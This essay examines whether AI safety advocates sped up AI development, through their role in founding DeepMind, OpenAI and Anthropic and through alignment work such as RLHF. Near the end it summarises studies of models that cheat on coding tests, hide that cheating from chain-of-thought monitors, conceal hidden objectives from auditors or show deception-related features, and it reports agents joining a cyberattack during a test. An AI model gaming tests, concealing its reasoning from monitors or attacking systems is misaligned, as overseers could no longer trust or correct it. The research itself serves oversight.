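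In private, the founders wrote more about Google. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman made many of their emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his suggestion of a "Manhattan Project for AI", run through a nonprofit but with pay like a startup's. The founders also planned for safety. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

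Musk's fears centred on DeepMind. He had invested in it and tried to buy it in early 2014, but lost to Google. He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. In a February 2016 email quoted by The Decoder, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever understood him to fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Hassabis felt betrayed because, in Mallaby's account, Musk had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board as a guest and then used what he heard there to help start a rival.

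The causal argument is weakest on motive. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control has little reason to start another company to build it faster, whereas someone who fears that a rival will control it has a strong one. Safety advocates had mostly warned about loss of control, but Musk and Altman, like the entrepreneurs in Landau-Taylor's account, acted on what the advocates said about AI's power. Musk and Altman also promised to make the technology open, which Ngo says was close to the opposite of what the early rationalists wanted.

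Ngo used to attribute OpenAI's founding to Silicon Valley's bias towards quick action. He now thinks that was too charitable and attributes it to a bias towards gaining power. If he is right, the advocates gave the founders a justification, and perhaps an idea of how much was at stake, but ambitious men might have found another. Altman's emails can't settle the matter. He wrote them at the time, which makes them better evidence than later recollections, but he was also trying to win over a wealthy partner.

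### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said, in Salon's lightly edited version, that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

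The three claims in Altman's statement are not equally good evidence, though believers in the backfire narrative often treat the whole statement as a confession. Altman can say with authority what interested him in AGI. He had no part in DeepMind's funding, so he may only be repeating the story that Mallaby later got from Thiel. He certainly took part in the decision to start OpenAI, but "critical" implies that the company would not exist without Yudkowsky, and Altman cannot know that any better than anyone else can.

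Altman also had reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics, and a critic who helped cause the problem is easier to dismiss. The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the Salon article and is hostile to both men's circles, thinks Altman was partly trolling. Altman argued that month that reaching AGI sooner could be safer, so he may have meant the post as a compliment. The post is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the founders, but we can infer little from it about how much later OpenAI would have started without him.

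### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy's grant cannot have caused OpenAI's founding, because it came more than a year later. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (March 2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

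Open Philanthropy knew what kind of organisation it was funding. Its sister foundation, Good Ventures, said in its notice of the grant that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art". Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but that did not make its judgement independent.

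How much Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant mattered to OpenAI depends on the comparison. It was 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but Ngo cites a report that they gave only about $133 million in total, which makes the grant more than a fifth of all the charitable funding OpenAI ever received. An insider replying in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* calls it a misunderstanding that the grant helped bring OpenAI into existence, and describes Altman's attitude as being that he would love to have Open Philanthropy involved but "no worries if not". That may have been true in early 2017. Musk left the board a year later and gave far less than he had promised, so the money could have become more useful. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 then made the grant small by comparison again.

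The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, the company must be getting recognition as a safety project instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He wrote this within weeks of the announcement, so his argument did not rely on hindsight. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much. That grant renewed a smaller one, which Open Philanthropy had made despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

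Ngo thinks that OpenAI's reputation as an authority on alignment depended on safety advocates' willingness to associate with it, and that without them the field could have disowned OpenAI's approach more easily. This harm is plausible but difficult to measure, because it would have worked through recruitment and reputation. The benefit of Karnofsky's board seat is no easier to establish. The insider says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but concedes that it is hard to tell what a board member changed.

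### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties of the three to the safety movement. Its founders were Dario Amodei, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, and colleagues who left with him. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that they distrusted Altman's handling of the company's deal with Microsoft and of the launch of GPT-3. They disagreed with Altman about safety, but she thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. One of those who left told her they were "on a clock", because each generation of models would cost more to train and a newcomer would soon be unable to catch up.

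Anthropic's first funders came from the same circles as its founders. Tallinn led a round of $124 million, of which he contributed $25 million, and Open Philanthropy's donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. The founders could perhaps have raised similar sums from ordinary investors, since GPT-3 had made them well known, but they would have had to look harder. Many early employees were also effective altruists. Without the safety movement, Anthropic would probably not have existed in the form it took in 2021.

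For Anthropic, the uncertain link is therefore whether its founding increased the danger. Most of its founders would probably have kept building models at OpenAI if they had not left, but by leaving they gave OpenAI a new competitor. The LessWrong *Book review* describes one result, taken from Mallaby's history. In 2022 Anthropic had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had not released it. OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to do so, and hurried ChatGPT out. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, companies lost their incentive to move gradually. So Anthropic's existence sped up a competitor's release even though Anthropic held back its own chatbot. But OpenAI already had the technology, so the rumour may have advanced the launch by only weeks or months.

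### Was the race coming anyway?

Concern about AI's risks played no part in creating much of the technology behind modern AI. Google started Google Brain, a team that trained large neural networks, in 2011. The next year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google bought their company in 2013, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory the same year. In 2017 eight researchers who were trying to improve machine translation, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design on which today's language models depend.

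Computing also became cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing power of graphics chips per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2020 would cost about $2.5 million in 2025. An executive who thought a giant language model was too risky at $10 million might have approved it at $2.5 million.

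Hao argues that particular people made a large difference. After OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have got $1 billion for a technology without a clear use. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley nobody else would have spent so much on scaling up language models before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI did so because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

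Hao's evidence is about who was willing to spend money and take risks, while AlexNet and the transformer are evidence of what researchers knew, so the two are compatible. Companies other than OpenAI had most of the necessary knowledge by 2020 but were slow to risk money on it. Google announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public. Without OpenAI, the boom would probably have come later, but it is hard to believe that it would never have come, given falling costs and commercial curiosity.

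Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. His reviewer on LessWrong doubts this, and says that much of the book's own analysis suggests Musk and Altman triggered the race for reasons unrelated to competition with China. Altman's first email to Musk also complicates Mallaby's view. Altman started a company because he thought nobody could stop AI, and the company then made AI harder to stop. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope", meaning that people feel free to hasten an outcome because they regard it as certain.

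Nobody appears to have published a calculation of how many years sooner powerful AI will arrive because of safety advocates. One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by "at least a few years". His guess concerns a chatbot rather than AI that could escape human control, and it covers everything OpenAI did, including what Musk and Altman would have done without the advocates.

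A hypothetical calculation shows what a proper estimate would need. Suppose there is a 50% chance that DeepMind would have started two years later without the safety movement, and that each year of its absence would have delayed powerful AI by three months. The expected acceleration is then 0.5 × 2 × 3 months, or three months. Tripling the delay per year would raise this to nine months. The histories provide some evidence for the first two numbers but almost none for how far one company's delay would have held back the whole field. The three companies' effects also can't simply be added together, because Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely in reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic split off from OpenAI. Without DeepMind, the other two might not exist in anything like their present form.

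Ngo objects to asking only what each person changed. If two groups do something harmful that would have happened with either of them missing, he holds both responsible. That is a moral judgement, but his objection also applies to measuring backfires. Legg might have become interested in AGI without Yudkowsky's talk, and might have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction. It is less clear that DeepMind would have started in 2010 if the talk, the Summit, the introduction and Tallinn's money had all been missing. The backfire narrative is about the movement as a whole, so the relevant counterfactual removes all of these together.

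### Building Friendly AI and warning about AI

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI that would reliably act in humanity's interests. Around 2013, according to Dai in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, MIRI planned to build one itself. He argues that people could have known then that the plan was bad, even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, and gives five reasons:

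- MIRI was relying on its own new and controversial theory of ethics.
- A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem.
- Success would have given a small group power over the whole world.
- Most people would not have trusted MIRI with the task if they had known about it.
- The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it hard for people who wanted a halt to attract attention and resources.

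Only the last reason concerns the founding of the companies. A commenter replied that Dai had treated two of Yudkowsky's decisions as one, though he described his reply as about three-quarters sincere and one-quarter devil's advocacy. Yudkowsky tried to build Friendly AI, and he also warned loudly about superintelligence and built a community around the issue, but he could have done either without the other. Introducing Hassabis to Thiel was part of the community-building. The commenter doubted that Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, because Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail and DeepMind chose a very different technical approach. But the commenter thought there was a strong case, at least on its face, that the warnings had hastened AI.

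The evidence from DeepMind fits the reply better than it fits Dai's claim. Yudkowsky helped the company with ideas and contacts, and neither Thiel nor Legg seems to have feared that MIRI would build AGI first. OpenAI's founders feared Google. People also disagree about whether MIRI really planned to build Friendly AI. Habryka remembers its strategy as making technical progress, creating a wider research field, and improving the judgement of powerful decision-makers. Others replied with a 2011 video in which Yudkowsky said that someone had to build Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us". After rereading the old discussions, Habryka was more inclined to accept that the strategic debate had been real.

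If the commenter is right, MIRI would not have slowed the race much by abandoning its plan to build Friendly AI. To avoid the harm, it would have had to give fewer warnings, but Dai himself had urged it in 2004 to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". The warnings also helped to create the field of alignment research, so a fair assessment has to consider that as well as their role in the founding of DeepMind. The commenter had mixed feelings about the result but thought that, by default, people whose lives are at risk should be told.

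### Is a safety-minded company at the frontier a benefit?

Some safety advocates accept that they helped to start Anthropic and are glad of it. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that Anthropic had done more high-quality alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place at the frontier. He added that the world now had a leading AI company that worried deeply about AI taking over and would probably support efforts to pause. Others argue that companies with safety-minded staff are the most likely to slow down under pressure from safety advocates, and that if only those companies did so, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead.

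The critic who guessed at OpenAI's effect on ChatGPT calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". In his view, they sped up AI development and gave mistaken reasons for thinking this improved safety. They had scaled up language models at OpenAI and published how they did it, then started a company that competed on capabilities. For example, in July 2023 Anthropic's Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic released a system that could operate a computer by itself. He admits that neither was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but says "'less reckless' is still reckless". He also warns that he set out to make the case against Anthropic, not to give a balanced assessment.

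The defence works best if Anthropic took a place that a more careless company would have filled, but there is little sign that it did. OpenAI, Google and Meta all kept competing after 2021, and Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023. Anthropic seems to have joined the other competitors rather than replaced one, so its defenders need to show that its research and its influence on the others outweigh the extra competition. Ngo also doubts that the company would give up its position when it mattered. He imagines its leaders reasoning that they are so altruistic that it would be "bad for the world if we lose ground", and so refusing to sacrifice much for a pause. He says he would feel significantly better about Anthropic's existence if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

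## Did alignment teams inside AI companies improve safety or speed up the race?

Defenders of early action count the alignment teams inside AI companies among its main successes, whereas Ngo thinks these teams did much of the work that made language models useful enough to set off the race. Both sides are partly talking about the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF made language models better behaved, which also made them easier to sell.

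### How RLHF works

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't make it follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. OpenAI corrected this in three steps when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions:

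1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many other requests, and people rank them. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answers more requests and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

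The reward model saves human labour because it can keep scoring answers after people stop. But it is an imperfect copy of their judgement, so the language model may learn to write answers that score well without being good. People can also give high rankings to answers that merely look right.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on simple tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. In one test, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose whichever looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

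Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, says he never expected basic RLHF to be enough, because people struggle to judge the consequences of an advanced AI's actions. He hoped to move on to methods that would help them, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements at all, so he wanted to show that the basic method worked.

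OpenAI's safety researchers then applied it to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that learned from human feedback to those of a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human writers. The researchers also deliberately trained for too long, and the summaries got worse even as the reward model's predicted ratings rose. According to a comment on *What just happened?*, Yudkowsky praised them for anticipating and measuring this failure.

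Long Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. These labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. All these figures come from OpenAI.

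ChatGPT followed in November 2022. A researcher on the team around then described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT was an earlier OpenAI model that searched the internet before answering questions. Within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which UBS analysts called the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet product.

### Ngo's charge, company by company

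In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers at all three leading companies built larger language models and then added RLHF, and that they described much of this as safety work.

At OpenAI, Amodei wanted models strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy in private, but he can find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. Several safety-minded researchers joined WebGPT, partly because of the argument that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A commenter who worked at OpenAI remembers telling them at the time that this was a poor reason to build it.

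DeepMind's leaders preferred to train AI in simulated worlds and paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models. This changed when Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, joined DeepMind. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. Hassabis had doubted RLHF would work because it "seemed too easy", but later said a real chatbot needed it.

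Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers built this assistant to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer, and that it became the predecessor of Claude. He also complains that Anthropic increasingly relies on AI systems to check other AI systems, when the original aim was to find principled ways for people to do it.

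These histories show that alignment researchers took part in the crucial projects, but not that the projects would have failed without them. Ngo also withdrew his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, after commenters pointed out that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months. He argues that the field did the reverse of what it had planned, but does not claim that the acceleration was bad for the world.

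### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

Christiano still defends his work on RLHF. He argues that researchers could not study its deeper failures until somebody built it, and that more ambitious methods need the same components. He also thinks it did little to speed up AI, because imitating good answers works nearly as well, others would have developed RLHF anyway, and safety researchers were too few to account for much of the field's progress. He guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thinks that work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

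Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and explained most of ChatGPT's success. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he thought RLHF gave companies much finer control over what their chatbots said. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had already improved.

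Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT result, in which people preferred a model more than 100 times smaller than the one it was compared with. He says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the two models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, differed only in that InstructGPT had been fine-tuned on human data. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all three training steps, while Christiano and Habryka disagree about what the last two add to the first, supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also found that people preferred RLHF to supervised fine-tuning alone, so Ngo's conclusion may still be right, but the hundredfold figure doesn't support it.

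The Reddit experiment is better evidence for Habryka, because a model trained with RLHF beat one about nine times larger that was trained by imitation. But the experiment covered only summaries, and a good summariser is not necessarily a good chatbot. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, raised the further concern that InstructGPT may have learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by asking contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors had similar preferences.

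A closer comparison is between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF and released it days before ChatGPT. Christiano called the improvement real but modest. Another commenter had found the older model's dialogue unimpressive and noticed a large difference as soon as he tried ChatGPT. OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two models, so neither impression shows the effect of RLHF alone.

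Habryka's other example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted users and told a journalist that it loved him. Habryka thought Sydney was too unreliable to be a viable product, and saw this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But he was relying on a guess by the independent writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained it.

They also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF if Christiano had not. Christiano named John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and could have been talked out of developing RLHF. Ngo likewise argues that the people most likely to release a chatbot before OpenAI were also alignment researchers. Schulman's readiness to do the work may therefore excuse Christiano but not the movement, since both men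 belonged to it. However, Christiano points out that researchers with no connection to alignment developed the transformer and the method of training it on large amounts of text.

Another commenter pointed out that this defence also discounts RLHF's benefits, since they too would have arrived anyway if somebody else would have developed it. Christiano replied that it matters when and how people do things. That applies to the harms as well, so a fair assessment depends on how much earlier both arrived.

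Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the harms than their argument suggests. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, when he put the total at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano thought that an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed that each of these extra dollars sped up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar invested in it, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to roughly three to ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more. They made these guesses in early 2023, before anyone could see how much companies would spend.

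### The argument about overhangs

Even if RLHF did speed up AI, Christiano thinks that holding it back might have been worse, because doing so could have created an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody could exploit suddenly. If language models are much more capable than people realise and companies have spent little on them, one striking demonstration could attract heavy investment and cause very fast progress. Christiano argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and the change would then have been more abrupt. He expects researchers to do most of their useful safety work on systems that are nearly dangerous, so he especially values time at that stage.

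The invented dates below show how the argument works and how it can fail. Stage A is when AI becomes capable enough for researchers to study the failures they fear, and stage B is when it could escape human control.

| Scenario | Stage A | Stage B | Time to study the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early push | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| Early push, fixed supply of chips | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |
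| Early push that attracts money for more chips | Year 3 | Year 4½ | 1½ years |

If the supply of chips is fixed, the early push makes dangerous AI arrive a year earlier but doubles the time available to study it. If the push also attracts enough money to expand the supply of chips, researchers lose time both before and after stage A.

Ngo thinks safety advocates talked themselves into accelerating almost everything. Some defended faster progress in algorithms, others more investment or greater public awareness, and each assumed that something else would stay scarce. Chips were the last resource they assumed would stay scarce. Altman once told Ngo that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger of a sudden jump in computing power. Ngo took this seriously until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories.

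He adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself through better software alone. In that case a shortage of chips would not hold it back, and using up the overhang would only have made self-improvement start sooner. A commenter on *What just happened?* replied that self-improvement would still go more slowly if it began when there were fewer chips. The commenter conceded that this argument weakens if impressive demonstrations cause people to buy more hardware. That seems to have happened after ChatGPT, so the third row of the table seems to fit events better than the second, though how well it fits depends on how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

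### What the teams discovered

The benefits of alignment teams go beyond RLHF, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that employ them. One benefit is evidence that misbehaviour is easier to catch by reading chains of thought, the working that recent models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60% of the cheating when it could see only the first model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

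The researchers then penalised the first model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. It learned not to write about cheating, but kept doing it. This gave AI companies a concrete reason not to train models to keep signs of misbehaviour out of their chain of thought.

Even without such training, a model's chain of thought can mislead. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Both papers help people decide how far to trust a chain of thought, but the readable reasoning came largely from efforts to make models more capable.

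Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

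Anthropic has since used such methods on models before release. A commenter on *What just happened?* cited Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In the report, a feature for concealed or deceptive actions became active as the model wrote a line of code that triggered an exploit. Another commenter offered to bet $90 against $10 that people will agree in 30 years that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably.

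Alignment audits combine several methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then examined the model. The three that could inspect the model and its training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not. This was a realistic test of the auditors but an easier problem than they would face in practice, because the researchers had planted one definite flaw for them to find.

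Anthropic has also pushed hard to automate alignment research, according to Ngo. The hope is that each generation of AI will be safe enough not to take over and useful enough to help researchers make the next one safe. Ngo doubts that this favours safety, because a model that is better at alignment research will usually be better at AI research in general. He also thinks a company could believe the plan was working until it failed.

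Some benefits of safety teams never appear in papers. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that the company once steered researchers away from discussing existential risk and towards applications in health and climate. Changing this took months of internal argument. The former employee says that the arrival of Irving and other safety researchers helped, and that the safety team could then publish more.

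### Benefit or luck?

Marks gave Ngo the most detailed reply. He leads a team at Anthropic that works on scalable oversight, or supervising AI in tasks that people cannot easily check. He says he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, but would change course if they turned out to have made things worse. He also accepts that alignment work made AI more profitable, and finds the overhang arguments weak. But he thinks Ngo takes for granted that the benefits are close to zero.

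He gives three ways today's AI could have been worse. Models could have tried to do the great damage they are capable of, which they mostly don't. They could have reasoned in a form nobody can read. And they could have been good at making money but useless for tasks without a clear right answer, such as investigating how another AI system behaves. He thinks building AI from language models probably had a large influence on all three.

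Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but said that most of them were ways "we 'got lucky' rather than things we did well". He declined to estimate how much the teams had helped, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably judge what would have happened without them. Marks agreed that there had been plenty of luck.

However, Ngo's answer fits badly with the history he gives. He says alignment researchers helped make language models the main route to powerful AI, first at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. If language models turned out to be easier to supervise than the game-playing agents DeepMind preferred, those researchers deserve some credit for that as well as blame for speeding up AI. The benefit would not have been entirely accidental, since Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing at the time that language models were a safer path, although he suspects they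 were mostly rationalising.

Marks's first example has also become harder to rely on. In July 2026, according to METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Alignment methods did not stop them. The incident means that good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about what agents will do under pressure. The methods may still help, because agents without such training might attack far more often.

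Marks himself compared some safety staff to engineers who improve the aim of weapons in wartime, hoping to spare civilians but aware that their army will fight better as a result. Ngo liked the analogy and said it would explain why Marks now publishes less, since Marks had mentioned that some of his recent work reveals commercial secrets or makes models more valuable.

### The end of the Superalignment team

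A team's benefits also depend on whether its employer keeps supporting it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues on the team asked how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and trained GPT-4 on the weak model's answers, which contained many errors. They also added a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to give confident answers even when these contradicted the weak model's. When the weak model was at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 trained this way performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the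 weak model. The method worked much less well for training reward models, the part of the problem closest to RLHF.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. Leike moved to Anthropic to do similar work, and Schulman, who had taken over alignment research at OpenAI, followed him there in August. In October, OpenAI dissolved another group, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. Ngo says this was the main reason he left.

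Alignment research at OpenAI continued after the Superalignment team closed. Baker and colleagues published their study of chains of thought ten months later, and some of the team's people and ideas survived at Anthropic. The team achieved less than OpenAI had promised, but it backfired only if the promise did harm that outweighed the value of the team's research. The promise could have done harm by persuading researchers to join OpenAI, for example, or regulators to leave it alone.

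Marks does not think safety staff should count on their influence inside companies. He says Anthropic's leaders have generally listened to good arguments, but he expects employees to lose leverage as AI takes over more of the companies' research.

### What would settle the sign

Working out whether alignment teams reduced or increased the danger requires at least three quantities. Let *w* be the number of weeks by which the teams brought powerful AI forward, *r* the risk that each lost week adds, and *b* the risk that their safety work removes. The net change in risk is *w* × *r* − *b*.

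Suppose, for illustration, that each week of acceleration adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and that the teams' work removes half a percentage point. If the teams sped up AI by four weeks, Christiano's highest guess for how much the release of ChatGPT did, they would have added only 0.04 points and done good overall. Speeding it up by two years would have added about one point, which outweighs the benefit of their work. One commenter on *What just happened?* thought the whole safety community could have accelerated AI by two to four years at most.

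OpenAI could help measure *w* by training some copies of an older model by imitation and others with RLHF, on the same budget, and offering them all to users through the same chat window. If people used the two kinds about equally, Christiano's view of ChatGPT would look much stronger. The experiment would not show how soon other companies would have developed RLHF, so historians would also have to look for teams without links to the safety movement that were training language models on human rankings before November 2022. The only other company Habryka knew to be doing this was Anthropic, which has such links.

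To measure *b*, outsiders would have to test the teams' methods on flaws nobody had planted. Companies could ask auditors to examine models with these methods before release, record their predictions, and later compare them with the failures users found. A second group of auditors would use only the checks an ordinary product team would run. The difference between the two groups' results would show what alignment research had added.

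Such tests would also need to separate safety from general ability. Richard Ren and colleagues compared the two across many models in *Safetywashing* (2024) and found that scores on about half of the safety tests they examined closely tracked general ability. A company could improve its scores on those tests just by building a more powerful model.

The risk per lost week, *r*, is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done with the extra time. If Christiano is right about overhangs, *r* could be negative for some of the early work, in which case speeding up AI would itself have made it safer.

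## What did training researchers achieve?

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It puts the growth at 3,000% in eight years, or a little over 50% a year, and attributes much of it to field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety.

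The training programmes can show that many of their graduates work on AI safety, but it is much harder to tell how many would have done so anyway. Some graduates went to work on making AI more powerful.

### How the programmes work

University groups, where students run reading groups, talks and retreats, are often the first step into AI safety work. Adam Kaufman, one of several people who describe their careers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, joined Harvard's group and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. Kaufman later worked with Redwood through MATS, a research fellowship, and now has a job there.

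BlueDot Impact teaches much larger numbers online. Its courses are free and take about 25 to 30 hours, according to the Longterm Wiki. Students read set material and discuss it in groups with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 450 people applied that year, 342 received places, and running the course cost about £440 per student. Ngo, now a severe critic of the field, designed the curriculum. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, spends about a month teaching the machine-learning skills that alignment researchers use.

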